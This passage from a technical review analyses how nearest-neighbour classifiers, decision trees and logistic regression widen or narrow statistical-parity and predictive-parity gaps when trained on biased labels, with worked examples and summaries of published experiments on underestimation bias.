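| k = 5 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 59% |
| k = 15 | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 62% |
| Logistic regression | 1 | 0 | 1 | 65% |

The accuracy column assumes groups of equal size. An analyst who chose the most accurate classifier would get the largest gap. The choice would gain almost nothing, because all four classifiers are right 48% to 50% of the time on true labels.

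The predictive-parity gap behaves differently. No classifier can tell suitable people from unsuitable ones within a group, so precision is simply the group's base rate. On recorded labels it is 0.60 in group A and 0.30 in group B wherever the classifier selects anyone, which gives a gap of 0.30. On true labels it is 0.60 in both groups and the gap is zero. In this example, then, the choice of classifier changes only the statistical-parity gap. (For logistic regression, precision in group B is undefined.)

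In *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018) generalise the sum to any number of classes and any pattern of randomly scattered label errors. Their formula treats the neighbours' labels as independent draws, as the example does. Its predictions closely matched the accuracy of nearest-neighbour classifiers on three image datasets.

### Copying a label and taking a vote

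The gap grows with k, the number of neighbours, because a majority vote widens differences in label rates. If 60% of the neighbours carry a label on average, the vote assigns that label more than 60% of the time, and if 30% carry it, less than 30% of the time.

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, prove that a 1-nearest neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training record, repeats the recorded share of each label within any group that it can recognise. If the nearest neighbours of new applicants look like a random sample of the population, the copied labels have the same distribution as the recorded labels. If a neighbour also nearly always belongs to the applicant's group, the shares match within each group as well.

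The theorem bounds the mismatch by ε + δ, where ε is the chance that the neighbour comes from the wrong group and δ measures how far the neighbours are from a random sample. The bound applies to shares of the whole population, so it is weak for small groups. If ε + δ is 0.05 and group B makes up a tenth of the population, the share selected in group B could be off by up to 0.50.

Nakkiran and Bansal note that the result fails for ordinary voting but holds for a variant that picks one of the k neighbours at random and copies its label. This variant would give a gap of 0.30 in the example at any k. A logistic regression would have the same gap if it selected each person at random, with probability equal to its estimate for that person. Converting an estimated probability to a yes or no, which all three families normally do at a threshold of 0.5, widens the gap.

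Gao, Yang and Zhou (2016), in *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor to Random Noisy Labels*, work out whom this step affects when the features do carry information. If the committee turns a share τ₊ of favourable labels into unfavourable ones and a share τ₋ of unfavourable labels into favourable ones, then:

recorded probability = (1 − τ₊ − τ₋) × true probability + τ₋

With a large k and plenty of records, the vote is wrong only for people whose recorded and true probabilities lie on opposite sides of 0.5. If τ₊ is 0.25 and τ₋ is 0, those are the people with a true probability between 0.50 and 0.67. Applicants above that range are still selected, and those below it would have been rejected even with unbiased records. If τ₊ rises to 0.5, the range extends to 1, so every member of group B with a true probability above 0.5 is rejected.

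Gao and colleagues propose moving the threshold to correct for the flipped labels. In the example, their rule lowers group B's threshold from 0.50 to 0.25, so four suitable neighbours out of 15 are enough. The share of group B selected then rises from 0.05 to 0.70, close to group A's 0.79. Applying the rule requires an estimate of the flip rate. Gao and colleagues estimate one rate for each kind of flip from the records, but a firm would need a separate estimate for each group.

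### Nearest neighbours: who counts as near

Label flips affect a nearest-neighbour classifier through the neighbours' labels and through the choice of k. Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Certifying the Fairness of KNN in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, point out that flips leave distances unchanged because distances depend only on features. The applicant therefore has the same neighbours, but with different labels. Analysts usually choose k by cross-validation, holding out one part of the records at a time and keeping the k with the fewest errors on the held-out parts. Flips can change which k that is. In the example, the error rate on recorded labels falls from 45% at k = 1 to 38% at k = 15, so cross-validation would favour k = 15, which also has the larger gap.

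The example also assumes that neighbours always come from the applicant's own group. The analyst's routine choice of how to scale the features strongly affects whether they do. Suppose ten ordinary features are each rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. Two people chosen at random then have an average squared distance of 2 on each feature, or 20 in total. A group attribute coded as 0 or 1 adds only 1 when the two people belong to different groups, so it hardly affects who the neighbours are. If the analyst rescales the group attribute too, belonging to different groups adds 4 when the groups are equally large and about 11 when group B makes up a tenth of the records, because a rare attribute has a small standard deviation.

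When group B is small, its members may also have few others of their group nearby. If k = 15 and only eight of the neighbours come from group B, the other seven come from group A, and the expected share of favourable labels among the 15 rises from 0.30 to 0.44. If half of the neighbours come from group A, the share is 0.45, and a vote of 15 selects 35% of group B instead of 5%.

In this example, the mixing helps group B because group A's labels are correct and the groups are equally suitable. It would do harm if the features meant different things in the two groups, as in Haider and colleagues' simulation of college applicants, where test scores predicted success only in the privileged group. Raising k in a sparse neighbourhood therefore has two opposing effects on group B, because the vote exaggerates more but more of the neighbours come from group A.

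### Decision trees: splitting the groups or merging them

A tree built on the example's records would normally split on postcode first, because the other features separate the labels only by chance. When a split separates the groups perfectly, it reduces Gini impurity by 2s(1 − s)d², where s is group B's share of the records and d is the difference in recorded base rates. If the groups are the same size, the reduction is 2 × 0.25 × 0.09 = 0.045. If group B makes up only a tenth of the records, the reduction is 0.016.

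If the tree stops there, 60% of the records in one leaf are labeled suitable and 30% in the other. It makes the same decisions as logistic regression and has a gap of 1. Without a stopping rule, the tree keeps splitting on test scores and experience until each leaf holds a single record. A new applicant then gets the label of one person, usually from the same group, so the tree selects about 60% of group A and 30% of group B, as nearest neighbors does with k = 1.

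Nakkiran and Bansal found this copying in practice. They trained trees to sort DNA sites into three types, after mislabeling a proportion of one type as another. Trees grown until every leaf held one record made the same mistake on about the same proportion of new sites, for proportions up to a half. Random forests, which take a vote among many such trees, made decisions much closer to those of the best rule. A forest of fully grown trees should therefore widen the gap in the example, even though each tree alone would not.

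Trees with a minimum leaf size fall between these extremes. A leaf of five records acts roughly like a vote with k = 5, but its labels are more one-sided than those of five people picked at random, because the algorithm chooses splits that separate the labels.

Stronger pruning can remove the gap. Suppose the analyst accepts a cut only if it reduces impurity by at least 0.02. With equal groups, the cut on postcode passes and the gap is 1. If group B makes up a tenth of the records, the cut fails and everyone ends up in a single leaf with a suitable share of 0.57, so the tree selects everyone and the gap is zero. With equal groups and a requirement of 0.05, the single leaf has a suitable share of 0.45, so the tree rejects everyone and the gap is again zero. Such differences in tree size are realistic. Cunningham and Delany (2020), in *Underestimation Bias and Underfitting in Machine Learning*,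 compared trees with 30 and 1,349 leaves on the same court records.

A tree trained without the group attribute can still use proxies for it. Suppose postcode indicates the right group for only 80% of people in each of two equally large groups. If the tree splits on postcode, the recorded base rates on the two sides are 0.54 and 0.36. A tree that stops there selects 80% of group A and 20% of group B, a gap of 0.60, which is twice the gap between the two groups' recorded base rates. A classifier that copied the label of one random person with the same kind of postcode would select about 50% of group A and 40% of group B.

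### Logistic regression: averages, thresholds and shared weights

Training an unpenalised logistic regression ends at weights that satisfy one equation for each feature:

Σ x × (p − y) = 0

The sum runs over all training records, x is the value of the feature, p is the predicted probability and y is the recorded label. If the feature is a group indicator (1 for group B, 0 for group A), only members of group B contribute to the sum. Their predicted probabilities must therefore add up to their number of favourable labels, so the average prediction in group B equals its recorded base rate. The equation for the constant requires the same match across all records, so group A's average prediction must also equal its recorded base rate.

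*Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) describes this match for every category of a categorical feature. *The Balance Property* (2026) proves that the match holds for the overall average and explains that it depends on the curve that converts the weighted sum into a probability. Logistic regression uses the curve that gives the equations this simple form, and the match generally does not hold for models with other curves.

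In the example, the constant is 0.41 and the weight on the indicator is −1.25, which gives probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30. These averages match the rates in the records exactly, but the decisions do not. A group could average 0.30 because everyone in it has a probability of 0.30, in which case nobody is selected, or because 30% of its members have a probability near 1 and the rest have one near 0.

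A penalty on the weights loosens the match, particularly for small groups. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) relates the mismatch to a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute weights. With this penalty, the mismatch in a group's average can be at most λ divided by the group's share of the records. If λ = 0.02, the limit is 0.04 for a group that makes up half of the records and 0.20 for one that makes up a tenth.

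A stronger penalty can change the gap abruptly. With equal-sized groups and no penalty on the constant, the two probabilities in the example always average 0.45. As the penalty increases, they move closer together from 0.60 and 0.30. The classifier's decisions stay the same until the higher probability falls below 0.50. The classifier then rejects everyone, and the gap drops from 1 to 0.

Logistic regression gives test scores the same weight in both groups unless products of group and score are added as features. This can partly correct for biased labels. Suppose the test is now informative. Half of each group score high, and 90% of the high scorers and 30% of the low scorers are suitable, so the true base rate is still 0.60. If the committee again flips half of group B's favourable labels, the recorded rates in group B are 0.45 for high scorers and 0.15 for low scorers.

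| | Recorded rate | Logistic regression's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, high score | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Group A, low score | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Group B, high score | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Group B, low score | 0.15 | 0.09 |

A tree with a leaf for each of the four combinations of group and score reproduces the recorded rates, so it selects only the high scorers in group A and has a statistical-parity gap of 0.50. Logistic regression must use one weight on the test for both groups, and group A's correct labels increase that weight. This raises its estimate for high scorers in group B to just above the threshold. It therefore selects the high scorers in both groups and has no gap, as a classifier trained on the true labels would.

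The margin is small when the groups are equally large, and flipping slightly more labels would remove it. If group B is a small minority, group A's records almost entirely determine the weight on the test, and the estimate rises towards 0.55. The predictive-parity gap is 0.90 − 0.45 = 0.45 on recorded labels but zero on true labels, so this classifier would look unfair to anyone who trusted the records.

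Shared weights can also do harm. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) studies a single straight line fitted to everyone when the features contain measurement noise. The noise flattens the line, so it underestimates a group whose average lies well above the population's. By the same reasoning, it overestimates a group with a low average, which may reduce the gap against a disadvantaged group. Fitting separate weights for each group would avoid the compromise of a single line but leave fewer records for each fit. When Chen and colleagues tried separate classifiers in preliminary tests, error rates rose for both groups.

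**Many weak proxies.** Because logistic regression adds up its features, it can combine proxies that a small tree would ignore. This happens in the example with uninformative features if nine independent clues replace the postcode, each indicating the right group for 60% of people. A cut on any one clue gives recorded rates of 0.48 and 0.42, so a tree with a single cut rejects everyone. Logistic regression effectively counts the clues and selects people for whom at least six point to group A, which includes 48% of group A and 10% of group B, a gap of 0.38. A larger tree could also combine the clues, but it would need several levels of cuts with enough records in each branch.

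Even two logistic regressions with the same features may make different decisions if their software searches for the weights in different ways. In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) found that stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little after each record or small batch, gives too much weight to weakly predictive features when training data are scarce. If most of the weak features point towards one class, their excess weights add up and the classifier predicts that class too often.

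In one simulation, the data had one strong feature for each class and 1,000 weak features, almost all of which pointed to the same class. Logistic regression predicted that class for about 74% of cases, although only 50% belonged to it. In related simulations, this excess shrank as training sets grew from 100 to 1,000 records. It was also smaller, and appeared in fewer settings, when the model was trained with L-BFGS, a method that uses all the records at each step.

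In the simulation with 1,000 weak features, a penalty on absolute weights reduced the excess from 24 to 6 percentage points but lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. On a colon-cancer dataset, the same kind of penalty raised the excess from 23 to 36 points. Leino and colleagues call the problem feature-wise bias amplification, and they measured it between classes rather than groups. It could widen a fairness gap if the weak features were proxies for group B and counted towards rejection, but the researchers did not test this.

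### Dividing errors into noise, bias and variance

Chen and colleagues' decomposition of the gap in error rates places these mechanisms on a common scale. For each group:

error rate = noise term + bias + variance term

For yes-or-no decisions, imagine training the same method on many samples of records and recording each person's most common decision. Bias is the share of people for whom that decision differs from the best rule's. Variance is how often a single training run departs from the most common decision. It counts as positive if the most common decision agrees with the best rule, and as negative if it doesn't, since a departure from a wrong decision is a correction. The noise term is the best rule's error rate multiplied by 2a − 1, where a is how often the classifier agrees with the best rule. (If people in a group differ, the calculation applies to each person and then averages.)

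In the original example, the best rule on the recorded labels selects group A and rejects group B. The last two rows of the table describe a tree with a single leaf that rejects everyone.

| Classifier | Group | Noise term | Bias | Variance term | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1, or a fully grown tree | A | 0.08 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| | B | 0.12 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| k = 15 | A | 0.23 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
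| | B | 0.27 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Logistic regression | A | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| | B | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Tree with one leaf | A | −0.40 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| | B | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

Small values of k and large trees mainly produce variance. Strong pruning produces bias, as does a k so large that the neighbours include records from the other group. Logistic regression has neither here because its form happens to be right, but with the informative test, its shared weight made it depart from the best rule for the recorded labels. Chen and colleagues recommend trying other model families when the gap comes mostly from a difference in bias, and collecting more records when it comes mostly from a difference in variance.

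The noise terms do not cancel between models here, as they do for squared error. Group A's noise term ranges from −0.40 to 0.40, although the labels are the same. Error rates are also a poor guide to selection. Switching from k = 1 to logistic regression raises the difference in error rates between the groups only from 0.06 to 0.10, but it raises the statistical-parity gap from 0.30 to 1.

Chen and colleagues left biased labels out of their study, but the formula also works with true labels. Under those labels, the best rule would select everyone in both groups. For group B, k = 1 has a bias of 1, a variance term of −0.30 and a noise term of −0.16, which gives an error rate of 0.54. Logistic regression has a bias of 1 and a noise term of −0.40, which gives 0.60. The unstable classifier, k = 1, has the lower error rate because it sometimes selects members of group B whom it would usually reject,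 and some of those selections are correct.

With real records, researchers can estimate variance by retraining on different samples. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) notes that experiments often cannot measure noise or bias directly, because both depend on the unknown best rule. Chen and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour method to get rough bounds on the best possible error rate for the Adult data: 0.10 to 0.19 for men and 0.04 to 0.07 for women. If those bounds are right, part of the difference in error rates between men and women would remain with any classifier that used the same features.

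### When the order changes

The ranking in the example, with k = 1 at one end and logistic regression at the other, depends on the recorded base rates being on opposite sides of 0.5. The table shows the statistical-parity gaps for other base rates, again with uninformative features.

| Recorded base rates, A and B | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 15 | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 1 |
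| 0.80 and 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 0.40 and 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

When both rates are above 0.5, logistic regression selects everyone, and when both are below, it selects nobody. In either case, it has the smallest gap of the four and k = 5 has the largest. Data sets with rare favourable outcomes resemble the bottom row. In the Adult data, for instance, Cunningham and Delany report that 30% of men and 11% of women have high incomes. A classifier with useless features would select almost nobody from either group, so the actual gap depends on how many men and women have features that raise their estimates above 0.5.

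More informative features bring the families closer together. Leino and colleagues derive a formula for how many people the best rule selects when the features follow bell curves with the same spread in both classes. It depends on the base rate and on the distance between the class averages, measured in standard deviations. Applied separately to groups with base rates of 0.60 and 0.30, treated as real, the formula gives:

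| Distance between classes | Selected, group A | Selected, group B | Statistical-parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Very large | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With perfect features, the best rule has the same gap as k = 1. *Algorithmic Factors Influencing Bias in Machine Learning* (Blanzeisky and Cunningham, 2021) also links weak features to too few favourable predictions for a disadvantaged group. Blanzeisky and Cunningham argue that a high irreducible error calls for simple models, which then underfit the data. Underfitting seems to be only part of the explanation, because the best possible rule in the table also selects too few members of group B when the features are weak. Leino and colleagues make the same point about classes, noting that correcting this kind of skew makes the predictions less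 accurate.

The pattern of label errors also matters. Drory and colleagues changed 20% of the labels in a collection of handwritten digits. A neural network still classified almost every digit correctly when the errors were scattered at random, but its accuracy fell to about 80% when the errors were concentrated among similar images. Their analysis of nearest neighbours predicts the same difference, because scattered errors are usually outvoted while concentrated ones form local majorities.

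Concentrated flips affect the fairness gaps differently. Suppose that half of group B live in one district, and that the committee recorded every suitable person there as unsuitable but judged the rest of group B correctly. The recorded base rate in group B is still 0.30. If the classifiers can distinguish the district, they reject everyone who lives there and treat the rest of group B exactly like group A. Group B is then selected at half group A's rate, so its selection rate and the statistical-parity gap are both 0.30 with k = 1, 0.34 with k = 5, 0.39 with k = 15 and 0.50 with logistic regression. The gaps are in the same order as before but much closer together. Everyone selected from group B lives where the labels are correct, so precision is 0.60 in both groups even on recorded labels. The predictive-parity gap is therefore zero for all four classifiers, although they reject every suitable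 person in the district.

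## Experiments that plant a bias and train all three classifiers

So far, the comparison has rested mostly on calculations with invented records. Cunningham and Delany (2020), in *Algorithmic Bias and Regularisation in Machine Learning*, tested real software on real records instead. They added an artificial disadvantaged group to two small datasets, trained seven standard classifiers on them and counted the favourable predictions. (This is an early version of the paper with the trees of 30 and 1,349 leaves.)

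### An artificial group in two small datasets

The two public datasets are User Knowledge Modelling and Wholesale Customers. The artificial group is a yes-or-no attribute that marks 15% of the records with a favourable label and 30% of the rest. If r is the share of all records with a favourable label, Bayes' rule gives the base rate in this group, called group B below:

base rate in group B = 0.15r / (0.15r + 0.30(1 − r))

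| | Knowledge | Wholesale |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 403 | 440 |
| Favourable label, all records | 26% | 32% |
| Base rate, group B | 15% | 19% |
| Base rate, everyone else (group A) | 30% | 36% |
| Base-rate gap | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Test records | about 269 | 220 |
| Members of group B among them | about 70 | about 55 |
| Members of group B with a favourable label | 10 or 11 | 10 or 11 |

The experiment leaves the labels unchanged, and the test records have the same imbalance as the training records. It therefore plants a difference in base rates rather than recording errors, and a classifier gains accuracy by using that difference. If Cunningham and Delany assigned the attribute at random within each class, belonging to group B halves a person's odds of a favourable label (0.15/0.30), and belonging to group A multiplies them by about 1.21 (0.85/0.70). The most accurate rule then selects a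 member of group B only if their probability of a favourable label, based on the other features alone, is at least 0.67, compared with 0.45 for a member of group A.

The seven classifiers came from scikit-learn: a decision tree, a random forest, gradient boosting, k-nearest neighbours, naive Bayes, logistic regression and a neural network. All used default settings, except that logistic regression and the neural network got extra iterations to finish training. By default, the decision tree has no size limit and k-nearest neighbours uses five neighbours.

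Cunningham and Delany measured the underestimation ratio, which is the share of a group that receives the favourable prediction divided by the share whose recorded label is favourable. At a ratio of 0.7, a classifier gives the favourable prediction to seven people for every ten with a favourable recorded label.

The decision tree, the random forest and gradient boosting did not select too few people, either overall or in group B, and sometimes selected slightly too many. Nearest neighbours, naive Bayes, logistic regression and the neural network all selected too few, with a larger shortfall in group B, which received less than 15% of their favourable predictions.

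This is a clear difference between classifier families trained on the same records, but it rests on very few people. Group B's test records contain only ten or eleven favourable labels, so one prediction more or less changes the group's ratio by about 0.1. The ratios appear only in charts, which makes it hard to say how far apart nearest neighbours and logistic regression were. Cunningham and Delany warn against treating trees as immune. They write that normal tuning would improve the other classifiers considerably, and that scikit-learn's options for limiting a tree may cause underestimation as a side effect.

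### From the ratio to the statistical-parity gap

A group's selection rate is its underestimation ratio, U, times its recorded base rate, r. The gap is therefore:

statistical-parity gap = U(A) × r(A) − U(B) × r(B)

Cunningham and Delany charted the ratio for everyone and for group B, but not for group A. The gap still follows from those two figures. If U and r without a letter refer to everyone, and s is group B's share of the test records, then:

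statistical-parity gap = (U × r − U(B) × r(B)) / (1 − s)

A classifier with both ratios at 1 reproduces the planted difference in full, with a gap of 0.15 on the Knowledge data and 0.17 on the Wholesale data. Cunningham and Delany point out that a good ratio only rules out underestimation and that the group may still be at a disadvantage.

Underestimation can make the gap smaller or larger. The table below applies the voting calculation from the previous section to the Knowledge base rates, for the extreme case in which the features reveal only a person's group.

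| Classifier | Selected, group A | Selected, group B | Ratio, group A | Ratio, group B | Statistical-parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully grown tree | 0.30 | 0.15 | 1 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 5 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Logistic regression | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The order of the ratios agrees with what Cunningham and Delany found. The tree does not underestimate, the other two do, and nearest neighbours underestimate group B more than group A. But the tree has the largest gap, and logistic regression has none because it selects nobody. The features in the real data are informative, so the real gaps will have been different. For example, if logistic regression had ratios of 0.95 in group A and 0.60 in group B, its gap would be 0.285 − 0.09, or about 0.20, and it would be worse than the tree on both measures.

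Underestimation widens the gap between the groups' selection rates only when group B loses more percentage points than group A. Because group A's base rate is about twice as high in both datasets, group B's proportional shortfall must be more than about twice group A's for this to happen. Cunningham and Delany's finding that group B received less than 15% of the favourable predictions shows only that its proportional shortfall was larger. This worsens the ratio of the selection rates, but doesn't show whether the difference between them grew.

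The two measures do diverge on the Adult income data. O'Neill and Costello (2023), in *Systematic Bias in Sample Inference and its Effect on Machine Learning*, discuss a random forest from the later version of Cunningham and Delany's paper. The forest predicted incomes above $50,000 for 26% of men and 8% of women, compared with 30% and 11% in the records. Women's ratio was lower (0.73 against 0.87), and their selection rate fell from 37% of the men's to 31%. The statistical-parity gap nevertheless shrank slightly, from 0.19 to 0.18. (A table in O'Neill and Costello's paper gives slightly different figures, which would put the gap at 0.18 in the records and 0.16 in the predictions.)

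Cunningham and Delany's main example on the same data is gradient boosting, trained once with 5 trees and once with 50. Accuracy was almost the same, at 85% and 86%. Both models predicted too few high incomes. The 5-tree model predicted them for only 6% of women, about 0.55 times the actual rate. This was five percentage points too low, so the gap between men and women grew only if the predicted rate for men fell by less than five points, which would leave it above 25%.

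The predictive-parity gap is harder to recover, because the underestimation ratio counts all selections, whether or not they are correct. The ratio equals the true-positive rate divided by precision. If it is 0.6 in group B and the classifier finds half of the suitable members, precision is 0.5/0.6, or 0.83. If the classifier finds only 30% of them, precision is 0.50. Without true-positive rates for each group, Cunningham and Delany's results are compatible with a predictive-parity gap in either direction. Blanzeisky's doctoral thesis, *Underestimation Bias in Machine Learning* (2024), likewise observes that underestimation concerns only how well the distribution of predicted labels matches the distribution in the data, and that it depends less on accuracy than comparisons of error rates do.

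### Why the default trees did not underestimate

Fully grown trees copy recorded labels, which explains why they did not underestimate, but not why some trees selected too many people. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2025), in *Analyzing decision tree bias towards the minority class*, found that one reason is how trees choose their cuts.

Suppose ten records are scattered at random along a feature that runs from 0 to 1, and one of them has a favourable label. A tree cuts halfway between neighbouring records. If the favourable record has neighbours on both sides, its region covers half the gap on each side. This averages 1/11 of the range, slightly less than the record's 1/10 share of the data. If it is the first or last record, its region also extends to the end of the range and averages 1.5/11, or 0.136. With a single feature, the average over all ten positions is exactly 0.10.

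With several features, the tree can cut on any of them. If the favourable record comes first or last on some feature, the tree cuts on that feature, because a single cut then isolates the record. The rare label therefore covers too much of the feature space. With two features, its expected share rises to 0.107, even if the tree has to make all its cuts on the same feature.

Phelps and colleagues also ran simulations without that restriction, using labels unrelated to any feature. Fully grown trees predicted the rare label 11% to 30% too often in datasets of 100 to 10,000 records. The simulations had no groups, but if a tree made 20% too many favourable predictions in both groups of the Knowledge data, the statistical-parity gap would rise from 0.15 to 0.18.

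In another simulation, Phelps and colleagues removed the excess by limiting the tree's depth. They trained trees on 500 records and repeated this 10,000 times. Only two of the ten features mattered. About 6% of cases had a 98% chance of the rare label and the rest had a 12% chance, for an overall rate of 17%. The average prediction was 1.10 times the true average for fully grown trees and 0.99 times for trees with at most two levels of cuts.

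The figure of 0.99 is for predicted probabilities, and it would be much lower for yes-or-no decisions. In this simulation, a two-level tree that learned the pattern perfectly would have well-calibrated probabilities, but 94% of cases would get a probability of 0.12 and be rejected at a threshold of 0.5. The tree would select only the remaining 6%, a severe underestimate with a ratio of 0.0625/0.173, or 0.36.

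Cunningham and Delany saw a similar effect when they predicted reoffending from court records. The larger tree had 1,349 leaves, with fewer than four training records in each on average, and the smaller tree had 30 leaves, with about 160 in each. The smaller tree was more accurate but predicted too little reoffending, particularly among white defendants. Choosing the tree size by accuracy would therefore have selected the tree that underestimated reoffending more.

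Reoffending is an unfavourable outcome, so underestimating it helped defendants here. The records show reoffending for 39% of white defendants and 48% of other defendants. A tree that predicts reoffending too rarely for white defendants in particular gives them more favourable predictions than the records justify, which can widen the gap between the groups.

Some trees underestimate even when the analyst sets no limit on their size. O'Neill and Costello trained a standard scikit-learn tree on the Adult and COMPAS data and compared its predictions with the records in more than 70 subsets of people. The tree tended to predict too few positives in subsets with low recorded positive rates. The correlation between a subset's recorded positive rate and the tree's relative error was 0.50 for Adult and 0.86 for COMPAS.

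The likely reason is that O'Neill and Costello converted every feature into categories. A tree cannot separate people who share the same category on every feature, so some leaves contain people with different labels, and the tree predicts the majority label. O'Neill and Costello describe this threshold effect but put more weight on another one. In their view, sound inference from a small sample should pull estimates towards 0.5, so that four favourable labels out of four suggest a probability of 5/6 rather than 1. This explanation is less convincing for standard trees, which use the raw share of favourable labels in each leaf. Also, 5/6 and 1 lead to the same decision at a threshold of 0.5.

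### Tuned classifiers and synthetic applicants

Blanzeisky and Cunningham trained the same seven types of classifier on a larger synthetic dataset and tuned them before comparing them. The data describe 5,000 college applicants, half in a favoured group and half in a discriminated one. Intelligence scores range from 80 to 120. SAT scores depend on intelligence and group, and admission depends on SAT score and chance, so the favoured group has a higher admission rate. They trained on 70% of the applicants, tested on the other 1,500, and reported the median underestimation ratio over 20 repetitions. The results therefore depend much less on a few individuals than those from the two small datasets.

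They first added random noise to the numeric features, which increases the error of even the best possible rule. They tuned all seven classifiers for balanced accuracy, the average of the true-positive rate and the share of unsuitable people correctly rejected. Underestimation of the discriminated group increased with the noise and was closely related to the loss of balanced accuracy. They mention no exception for trees.

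They then varied the strength of regularisation, which keeps a model simple, in the decision tree, gradient boosting, logistic regression and the neural network. Stronger regularisation increased underestimation in all four. They left out nearest neighbours, although a larger k would have simplified that model too.

**Imbalance.** They varied the overall share of favourable outcomes from 10% to 30%, and the rate for the discriminated group from 10% to 50%. Underestimation was worst when both were 10%.

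The trees' advantage in the earlier experiment therefore appears to depend on their settings. Cunningham and Delany compared an unrestricted tree with a logistic regression that scikit-learn penalises by default and a five-nearest-neighbour classifier, so they were partly comparing a model without regularisation with models that had some. Regularisation can't be the whole explanation, because scikit-learn's gradient boosting uses shallow trees by default and also did not underestimate. However, a hundred shallow trees added together can still fit the training records closely. The later results don't prove that tuned trees are no better than tuned logistic regressions. Blanzeisky and Cunningham also published charts without tables of scores, and they don't rank the classifier families.

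Cunningham and Delany's neural-network experiment helps separate the effect of regularisation from that of the planted imbalance. They increased the penalty on the network's weights step by step, once with the artificial group at 30% of both classes and once with it at 15% of the favourable class. A strong penalty caused underestimation in both versions. With equal base rates, the group's ratio was about the same as the overall ratio, so the statistical-parity gap stayed close to zero. The group's ratio fell further than the overall one only with the planted imbalance. In this experiment, regularisation therefore amplified a difference between the groups that was already in the records, rather than creating one.

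Even classifiers from the same family can have very different underestimation ratios when trained on the same data. Blanzeisky and Cunningham (2021), in *Using Pareto Simulated Annealing to Address Algorithmic Bias in Machine Learning*, trained logistic regressions for both high balanced accuracy and an underestimation ratio of 1. Their method repeatedly changes one weight at random and keeps the change if it helps. To avoid getting stuck, it also accepts some changes for the worse, but less often as training continues.

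The method brought the disadvantaged group's ratio close to 1 on a synthetic dataset and on reduced versions of the Adult and recidivism data, with little loss of balanced accuracy. The ratio was better than with ordinary training in all three cases. The model was still a logistic regression, so its form alone can't have caused the shortfall. Because the model includes the group attribute, changing the constant and the weight on that attribute can raise or lower each group's selection rate separately. Ordinary training minimises only prediction error, so it does not set these weights to control selection rates.

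Blanzeisky and Cunningham found that accounting for underestimation when tuning the settings was much less effective, improving the ratio by only 2% in preliminary tests. Changing the training data had a far stronger effect, but the effect was difficult to control. They doubled the discriminated group's favourable records by adding altered copies of other records, then trained a neural network. With one copying method, the network's ratio ranged from 0.21 to 3.3, depending on how rare favourable outcomes were and how well represented the group was. Choosing the number of copies by cross-validation brought the ratio close to 1.

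Nearest neighbours received less attention in these papers, but Blanzeisky's thesis covers case-based reasoning, which also decides by looking up similar past cases. Blanzeisky found underestimation there too, and reduced it either by identifying the stored cases behind the biased predictions or by learning a new distance measure. Learning a new measure changes which people count as similar, and therefore the method's inductive bias.

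### Picking the best of five candidates

*Study of the influence of a biased database* (Wang, Saillet and colleagues, 2025) simulates a task closer to the firm's. Five candidates compete for each job, and each has five objective scores, five attributes that may lead to discrimination, and five features that correlate with those attributes and so act as proxies for them. The candidate with the highest average objective score should get the job.

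In the discrimination scenarios, the recruiter places everyone whose attributes average at or below a threshold behind all the other candidates, whatever their scores. The attributes are yes-or-no values in one version and continuous in another. Wang and colleagues set the thresholds to exclude about 3%, 19%, 50%, 81% or 97% of candidates. In the self-censorship scenario, the recruiter excludes nobody, but some candidates perform below their ability because they expect to be stereotyped. Each unfavourable attribute lowers one objective score by a fixed amount.

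The design determines the bias in the hiring records. If c is the excluded share, the recruiter hires the best candidate whenever that person is not excluded, and one time in five when all five candidates are excluded, so the probability of hiring the best candidate is (1 − c) + c⁵/5. A similar calculation gives the difference in hiring rates between candidates above the threshold and those below it.

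| Candidates excluded | Recruiter hires the best candidate | Gap in hiring rates |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 97% | 0.21 |
| 19% | 81% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 51% | 0.38 |
| 81% | 26% | 0.60 |
| 97% | 20% | 0.76 |

The true gap is zero in every row, because attributes and objective scores are independent and everyone has a one-in-five chance of being the best candidate.

Wang and colleagues trained each method on 5,000 recruitments and tested it on 500, repeating this with 100 datasets for every combination of settings. The training data recorded who had been hired but not which candidates had competed with each other. In each test recruitment, the method picked the highest-scoring of five candidates, and the researchers checked whether that candidate was the best. Every method thus selected a fifth of the candidates. The methods did not use a threshold of 0.5, so the experiment compares how they rank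 people.

The five methods were nearest neighbours, logistic regression with all features, logistic regression with selected features, a support vector machine and a small neural network. Wang and colleagues left out decision trees because, even after training on unbiased records, a tree picked the best candidate less than 80% of the time, while the other methods all exceeded 80%. The task suits trees badly because a tree has to approximate an average of five scores with many separate cuts. The experiment therefore covers only two of the three main families.

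Logistic regression was right about 97% of the time after training on unbiased records, but only about 55% of the time in the worst cases of the self-censorship scenario. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The other version of logistic regression, the support vector machine and the neural network gave much the same results. Wang and colleagues conclude that the more complex methods were no better than logistic regression, but add that they had not fully tuned those methods.

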